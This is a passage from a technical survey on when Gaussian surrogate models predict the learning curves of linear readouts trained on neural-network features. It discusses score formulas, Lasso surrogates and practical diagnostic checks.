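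Alignment matters because it increases the covariance between the label and the nonlinear parts of the neurons. Without a spike, a neuron's input has a typical correlation of $1/\sqrt d=0.05$ with the label's projection. With a spike, at $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=20$, this correlation is $\sqrt{21/420}\approx0.22$. The covariance of the label with the degree-$k$ part of a neuron scales like the $k$-th power of the correlation. Across $p=400$ neurons, the vector of these covariances has a length of about $\sqrt p\times0.22^2=1.0$ for the quadratic part, compared with 0.05 without the spike. For the cubic part, the length is about 0.22 with the spike and 0.0025 without it.

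Demir and Doğan describe the change as a phase transition, with a noisy linear regime when the correlation is of order $1/\sqrt d$ and a nonlinear one above it. The estimate suggests a more gradual change. Their theorem assumes that $\delta$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$, and in that range the quadratic length $\sqrt p\,\delta/d$ still goes to zero, but slowly. The quadratic part should remain in the limit once $\delta$ reaches order $\sqrt d$, and the cubic part at order $d^{2/3}$. Moniri and colleagues found the same thresholds for the step size, with $\eta^2$ in place of $\delta$. The noisy linear model is wrong at practical sizes, but some of the nonlinear gain at $d=400$ may therefore be a finite-size effect, especially for odd activations, which the theorem requires and which have no quadratic part.

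### Longer training and class clusters

Exact results become scarce after the first few gradient steps. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (October 2026) follows stochastic gradient descent over many steps in networks whose width grows in proportion to $d$. It identifies an early "Gaussian-closure" regime, in which simple closed equations describe the dynamics. This regime accounts for the first two stages in which the error falls, but later stages need a different description.

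More is known about narrow networks, in which the number of neurons stays fixed while $n$ and $d$ grow. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, derive a threshold for $n/d$ that determines whether gradient descent learns the relevant directions. Training first learns the directions of large gradients. Later, when the gradient is small, training follows directions in which the loss surface curves downward. The one-step theory describes only the first phase. Since a narrow layer has few features, its learning curve can be analyzed without replacing them with Gaussian ones, and the threshold can't be assumed to hold for wide layers.

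Training on class labels also tends to pull the features of each class together, and the conditional surrogate shows how this can begin. Suppose the label is the sign of $t$ and the neurons use the error function. After a step with shift $r$, the mean output of a neuron at projection $t$ is $\mathrm{erf}(rt/\sqrt3)$. With $r=10$, this mean is above 0.9 or below $-0.9$ for 84% of inputs, so the features form two groups, one for each class, and vary little within each group. As with other clustered data, one Gaussian per class describes them better than a single Gaussian, but it still fits poorly for inputs near the boundary, where the mean passes continuously from one group to the other.

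Inputs can also be clustered before training starts. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) shows that in this case the features are again equivalent to Gaussian ones, given the input's cluster and its projection on the spike, and that the network has the same training and test errors as a polynomial model.

These results are consistent with the Fashion-MNIST experiment of Loureiro and colleagues, in which the ridge formula still held after 200 epochs. The surrogate that failed for Ba and colleagues after 30 steps takes its covariances from the noisy linear model. Loureiro and colleagues measured the covariances of the trained features directly, so their surrogate included any spikes that training had produced.

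## How to test the replacement and what to use instead

A surrogate built from the measured covariances of a trained layer has the right second moments, however training changed the weights. It can still fail because of the shape of the feature distribution. In 2026, Yaakoubi and colleagues derived a formula for the part of this shape that affects the score, and the formula suggests several checks.

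### A non-Gaussian part plus Gaussian noise

Imagine training the readout on many independent training sets of size $n$, and let $\bar w$ be the average of the fitted weights. The score of any one of these readouts on a fresh input is approximately

$$a\approx\bar w\cdot\varphi(x)+\sigma_a\,g,$$

where $g$ is a standard Gaussian, independent of the input and its label. The noise comes from the choice of training set. Each sample contributes a little to the deviation $\hat w-\bar w$, so the projection of this deviation on a given feature vector should be nearly Gaussian. Its variance is the quadratic form $\varphi^\top C\varphi$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the fitted weights. If quadratic forms concentrate, this variance is close to $\sigma_a^2=\mathrm{tr}(\Omega C)$ for almost every input.

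The score is therefore Gaussian exactly when $\bar w\cdot\varphi$ is. Adding independent Gaussian noise can smooth a non-Gaussian distribution but cannot make it exactly Gaussian. In all other directions the features may be far from Gaussian, as long as their quadratic forms concentrate.

For a ridge penalty and features with mean zero, $\bar w$ and $\sigma_a$ solve

$$\lambda\bar w=\frac1V\,\mathbb E\big[(A-a)\,\varphi\big],\qquad \sigma_a^2=\frac{\mathbb E[(A-a)^2]}{V^2}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\omega_i^2}{(\lambda+\hat V\omega_i)^2}.$$

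$V$, $\hat V$ and the score after training, $A$, are defined as in the Gaussian calculation, but the averages now run over the true joint distribution of features and labels, and over $g$. The drawback is that $\bar w$ has $p$ unknown entries, whereas the Gaussian equations involve only the single number $m$ in its place.

With the square loss, $A-a$ is proportional to $y-a$, so means and covariances determine these averages, as in Mai and Liao's model. With other losses, the averages also depend on other features of the distribution. For example, suppose the gap $y-a$ between a sample's label and its score before training has mean zero and variance 1, and $V=0.5$. The absolute-value loss moves the score toward the label by at most $V$. If the gap is always $+1$ or $-1$, the score moves by 0.5 every time, so the mean squared movement is 0.25. If the gap is Gaussian, the mean squared movement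 is 0.185. With the square loss, it is 0.111 in both cases.

### Two experiments where the surrogate fails

The earlier experiment of Yaakoubi and colleagues used 30 two-humped features, 50 training samples, and the loss $(1-\eta)(y-t)^2+\eta\,|y-t|$ with a ridge penalty, varying $\eta$ from 0 to 1. The Gaussian surrogate predicted the test error only at $\eta=0$, the pure square loss.

With only 30 features, a few large weights are enough to make the score $\bar w\cdot\varphi$ non-Gaussian. If the weights were spread evenly over thousands of independent features, the score would be Gaussian by the central limit theorem, and the surrogate should work for the mixed loss too. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how common the failure is in wide layers.

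In their other test, Yaakoubi and colleagues used MNIST, with the digits 3 and 6 in one class and 4 and 7 in the other, and raw pixels as features. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the scores fitted the histogram badly and gave the wrong classification performance, while the score formula matched both the histogram and the performance. They also replaced the images with Gaussian vectors with matching moments, and the performance again differed substantially from that on the real images. Since each class consists of two different digits, its scores probably form two overlapping groups, which even one Gaussian per class would fail to capture.

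### Which steps have proofs

Yaakoubi and colleagues proved that the fitted weights deviate from their average by only about $1/\sqrt n$ in any fixed direction. The proof assumes a smooth convex loss, a smooth and strongly convex penalty, and data that satisfy the Gaussian Poincaré inequality up to a constant factor.

Yaakoubi and colleagues do not prove the conjectured comparison inequalities or the Gaussian shape of the deviations, though they know of no counterexample to the Gaussian shape in the proportional regime. The equations for $\bar w$ and $\sigma_a$ also require the solution to be unique and stable.

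*A Central Limit Theorem for Regularized M-Estimators* (Louart, 2026) supplies part of the missing argument. For quadratic penalties and smooth losses whose second derivative stays above a positive constant, it proves that the deviations become Gaussian in every fixed direction in which they don't vanish. The logistic loss doesn't qualify because its second derivative approaches zero for confident predictions, but adding a small multiple of the squared score would make it qualify.

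In November 2026, largely the same group proved the whole score formula for another class of problems. *An Asymptotic One-Sample Surrogate for Non-Gaussian ERM with General Convex Regularization* (Zhang, Louart and colleagues, 2026) covers ridge and other strongly convex penalties, as well as the Lasso. The Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. This penalty has a kink at zero, so the earlier derivation does not apply to it.

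Their surrogate replaces the $n$ training samples by one Gaussian vector $G$ with the second moments of the features. If the training objective is the sum of the losses plus a penalty $\rho(w)$, and the score is $w\cdot\varphi/\sqrt n$, the surrogate weights minimise

$$\rho(w)+\frac\nu2\,w^\top\Sigma\,w+\beta\,G\cdot w-\sqrt n\,\eta\cdot w,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the second-moment matrix of the features. The number $\nu$ is the curvature that the loss supplies, $\beta$ is the strength of the noise from the finite training set, and the vector $\eta$ is the pull of the labels. All three come from equations that average over the true distribution of features and labels. For the Lasso with uncorrelated features, each weight is a noisy pull that the penalty shrinks by a fixed amount, or sets to zero if the pull is smaller than that amount.

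The weights can then be far from Gaussian, since a single weight may be zero with positive probability. Zhang and colleagues proved that the score can still have Gaussian noise, because it sums over many weights. The score formula therefore does not require Gaussian weights.

The theorem holds in the proportional regime under these conditions:

- The features and label together satisfy a Poincaré inequality, and the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ lie between two positive constants. This excludes ReLU features with their mean left in, because the mean has a length of order $\sqrt p$. It also excludes layers of low rank, such as the Fashion-MNIST layer whose rank fell to 380 out of 2,352.
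- The loss is convex and curved everywhere, with four bounded derivatives. The logistic loss qualifies. The square loss doesn't, because its slope is unbounded, and Zhang and colleagues left out the extra estimates it would need.
- For the Lasso, no projection of the features may fall close to zero too often. ReLU layers generally violate this even after centring. Two neurons are both off on some inputs, and a combination of the two with average zero is then exactly zero.
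- The noise $\sigma_a$ must not vanish, and the surrogate weights must stay bounded. For the logistic Lasso, it is enough that every input leaves both labels with at least some fixed probability.

### The diamonds experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on a public table of about 54,000 diamonds, predicting whether the price exceeds \$3,000. They turned each diamond's size, cut, colour and clarity into 64 features and added Gaussian noise to them. They then appended a constant and 191 features of pure noise, giving $p=256$ features, with $n=512$ training samples. They fitted Lasso-penalised logistic regression on 1,000 independent training sets at each of 15 penalty strengths.

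From the score formula, the error rate of a classifier with labels $\pm1$ is

$$\mathbb E\left[\Phi\left(-\frac{y\;\bar w\cdot\varphi}{\sigma_a}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. Its predictions differed from the measured average error by at most 0.044 percentage points. For comparison, they fitted Gaussian mixtures to the same data and computed the learning-curve equations for those. With one Gaussian per class the predicted error was visibly wrong, and ten per class still left a visible gap. The mixture equations did match simulations on data drawn from the one-Gaussian mixture, so the fault lay in the mixture as a description of the diamonds and not in the equations.

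They also applied the equations of Yaakoubi and colleagues to smoothed versions of the Lasso penalty, which lie outside that theory's assumptions. The predicted histogram of scores looked right, but the predicted noise $\sigma_a$ was too small. This error wasn't visible in the histogram because the term $\bar w\cdot\varphi$ dominated it.

The close agreement is less informative about trained networks than it looks, because a trained layer lacks two properties of this data. The added noise makes the data much smoother than the original table, and three quarters of the features are independent Gaussians.

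In a separate simulation, Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of feature shape. They used a loss that grows linearly for large errors, with $n=200$ and $p=400$. Of the 400 features, 100 had two-humped distributions and came in correlated groups of ten. The noise $\sigma_a$ was 0.029 with these features and 0.047 with Gaussian features that had the same covariance.

### Checking a frozen layer

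Suppose we want to predict the learning curve of a new readout on a trained network with frozen hidden layers. The checks need a pool of $N$ labelled examples that were not used to train those layers. Features of examples that were used to train them fit their labels better than features of new examples do, and no later check would reveal this.

The pool size $N$ has to be much larger than both $n$ and $p$. If every true eigenvalue of $\Omega$ is 1, the measured ones lie between 0.47 and 1.73 at $N=10p$, and between 0.81 and 1.21 at $N=100p$. To check whether the pool is large enough, we can compute the predicted curve from half of it and again from all of it. If the curve moves, the pool is too small. A stable curve shows only that sampling error is small, and the surrogate may still be wrong.

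The test examples should be separate from the training subsets. Loureiro and colleagues measured the test error on the whole pool, including the training subset, because they treated the pool as the entire population. For a student that fits its training data perfectly at $n=N/10$, the error on the whole pool is 10% lower than the error on the remaining examples.

**Does the curve match for the loss and metric in use?** A match in squared error is weak evidence of a match in the rate of wrong signs, so the comparison has to use the same loss and metric as the application. It should also cover a range of $n$, because a match at a single setting can be accidental, as it was for the mixture at one noise level in Mai and Liao's example. With a small penalty, the curve is most sensitive to variation in feature length just above $n=p$. Agreement in training error is weak evidence, as the random-teacher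 experiments showed, and agreement for one label doesn't guarantee agreement for another label on the same features.

A mismatch between the formula and the experiment can also come from the finite size of the problem or a bug in the code. To separate these causes, we can train the readout on simulated Gaussian vectors with the measured covariances. If the formula matches the results on these vectors but not on the real features, the mismatch comes from replacing the features with Gaussian vectors.

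For two equally common classes with labels $\pm1$, a quicker test is to measure the correlation between the label and the score on held-out data. In the single-Gaussian model, this correlation cannot exceed $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, because the label depends only on a Gaussian signal. If it is higher, no such model can describe the classifier, but a lower correlation doesn't show that the model is right.

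A histogram of the held-out scores can reveal separate humps or heavy tails, like those Loureiro and colleagues found for real CIFAR-10 images. But the histogram can look non-Gaussian when the Gaussian replacement predicts well, and Gaussian when it predicts badly, as the two-humped features and the sign-flip example showed.

Plotting the scores of each class separately reveals the failure in the sign-flip example, because the density in the positive class jumps by a factor of three at zero. The single-Gaussian model predicts a smooth, skewed curve for each class, while a model with one Gaussian per class predicts a bell curve. A skewed histogram within a class is therefore evidence against the second model but not the first.

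Training noise can also hide the non-Gaussian shape of the distribution of $\bar w\cdot\varphi$. Suppose $\bar w\cdot\varphi$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $\sigma_a=1$. Its fourth moment is 1, but the score, rescaled to variance 1, has a fourth moment of 2.5, much closer to the Gaussian value of 3. At larger $n$ the noise shrinks and the score's distribution shows two peaks.

It is therefore better to train on, say, 20 disjoint subsets, average the weights, and plot a histogram of $\bar w\cdot\varphi$ on held-out inputs. The average still contains one twentieth of the noise variance. A second histogram, of $(\hat w-\bar w)\cdot\varphi$, should be Gaussian with the predicted noise variance $\sigma_a^2$. This comparison revealed the wrong noise level in the diamonds experiment.

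**Do the feature vectors vary in length?** A vector of 1,000 independent standard Gaussian features has length about $31.6\pm0.7$. If each vector is multiplied by a random factor whose square is 0.2 or 1.8, the length is about 14 or 42. A Poincaré inequality rules out such a spread because the length has a gradient of size 1, so its variance must stay bounded.

Length alone is a crude measure, though, because it varies a lot even for exactly Gaussian features if a few directions carry most of the variance. With a participation ratio of 9, which Karkada and colleagues measured for CIFAR-5m pixels, the squared length of a Gaussian vector has a standard deviation of 47% of its mean. Constant length doesn't guarantee equivalence either. In the earlier example with a single nonzero feature per sample, all the vectors have the same length, but ridge regression doesn't follow the surrogate.

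The quadratic form that the theory actually uses avoids both problems. For held-out inputs and one real training set, compute

$$V(x)=\frac1n\,\varphi(x)^\top(\hat\Omega+\lambda I)^{-1}\varphi(x).$$

The inverse gives less weight to directions with large variance, and the matrix $\hat\Omega$ shows which features occur in the training set. In the single-feature example, $V(x)$ is very large for inputs whose only feature never occurred in training. If the Gaussian replacement holds, the values of $V(x)$ should be close together, and simulated Gaussian vectors show how much spread is normal at the given size. The formula is exact for the square loss and a reasonable first check for other losses.

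**Are the outlying eigenvectors related to the labels?** Gradient descent and class clusters both produce eigenvalues of $\Omega$ far above the rest. If the label has mean zero, its correlation with the projection $e_i\cdot\varphi$ onto eigenvector $e_i$ is $b_i/\sqrt{\omega_i\rho}$. In a pool of 10,000 examples, an unrelated direction has a correlation of about 0.01. A plot of the average label against the projection shows whether the relation is linear. It is worth making for every outlier, because a label that depends on the square of the projection can have zero correlation with it. If the correlation is well above 0.01, a histogram shows whether the projection is Gaussian.

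An outlying eigenvalue alone doesn't show that the weights have learned something useful for predicting the label. In *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Demir and Doğan (2026) trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons by stochastic gradient descent, using one fresh sample per step. The label depended on a single projection of the input. After they removed the part of the first-layer weights along that projection, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the remaining weight vectors was about 63, compared with about 4 at the start, although these weights respond only to input directions that don't affect the label. In their simulations, freezing the directions of these weights lowered the test error, so the outlying eigenvalues added noise rather than signal.

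The absence of outlier eigenvalues doesn't guarantee that the surrogate works, either. Wen and colleagues give an example that uses all quadratic functions as features. Every eigenvalue of the covariance is 1, but the surrogate still fails for a single-index target, and only the histogram of $\bar w\cdot\varphi$ shows the failure.

### Choosing a replacement

A more detailed model needs more quantities from the same pool:

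| What the checks find | Replacement | What it needs beyond $\Omega$, $b$ and $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| $V(x)$ varies by a common scale | Gaussian vectors with the true scales | The distribution of one number per input |
| Scores Gaussian within each class | One Gaussian per class | A mean vector and a covariance matrix for each class |
| Non-Gaussian along a few known directions | Features that are Gaussian once those projections are fixed | The mean and covariance as functions of the projections |
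| Non-Gaussian score without a simple cause | The score formula | The $p$ entries of $\bar w$, for each $n$ |

Varying length is the cheapest failure to repair. If each feature vector is a Gaussian vector times an independent scale $\tau$, ridge regression needs only one change to the equations:

$$\hat V=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\tau^2}{1+\tau^2V}\right]\quad\text{in place of}\quad\hat V=\frac1{1+V}.$$

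When $p$ is large and $\Omega$ is known accurately, $\varphi^\top\Omega^{-1}\varphi/p$ estimates the squared scale $\tau^2$ for each input. If the scale also predicts the label, the replacement must preserve the joint distribution of scale and label.

The number of examples per class usually limits a model with one Gaussian per class. For $p=2{,}000$ features, each covariance matrix has about two million distinct entries, and estimating it takes many more than 2,000 examples of that class. CIFAR-100 has only 600 images per class. Assuming one covariance matrix for all classes reduces the number of examples needed per class, but it ignores the differences in covariance that made the single-Gaussian model fail for Pesce and colleagues. In the diamonds experiment, using ten Gaussians per class on 64 features required estimating about 43,000 numbers, and the prediction was still inaccurate.

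Conditional Gaussian models are easy to build when a formula supplies the mean and covariance, as for a random layer or a layer after one gradient step. For any other trained layer, we would have to sort the pool into bins by the projection $t$ and estimate both in each bin, so ten bins require as many estimates as ten classes. *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning* (2025) proves a conditional equivalence of this kind for transformers that learn from examples in their input. The features there are Gaussian once the data source and the projections on the spiked directions are fixed.

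Yaakoubi and colleagues connect these models to the score formula. If the features have mean $\mu(t)$ and covariance $\Sigma(t)$ at a given $t$, the score is approximately

$$\mu(t)\cdot\bar w+\sqrt{\bar w^\top\Sigma(t)\,\bar w+\sigma_a^2}\;g,$$

so its distribution follows from an average over $t$ alone. They left a systematic study of the resulting equations to future work.

The general score formula needs no model of the features, because it uses the pool as their distribution. But each evaluation of the equations runs over the whole pool, and the equations must be solved again for each $n$. The vector $\bar w$ can also fit chance patterns in the pool, so I expect the same drift that Loureiro and colleagues saw when $n$ approached $N$. For classes with different covariances, Yaakoubi and colleagues give a version with a separate $V$, $\hat V$ and $\sigma_a$ for each class, which rests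 on the same kind of conjecture.

A pool large enough to estimate any of these models is also large enough to train readouts on subsets and measure the learning curve directly up to moderate $n$. Fitting the readout is a convex problem and usually takes little compute. The models are worth estimating mainly when we need curves for many penalties or want to know which property of the features causes the error.
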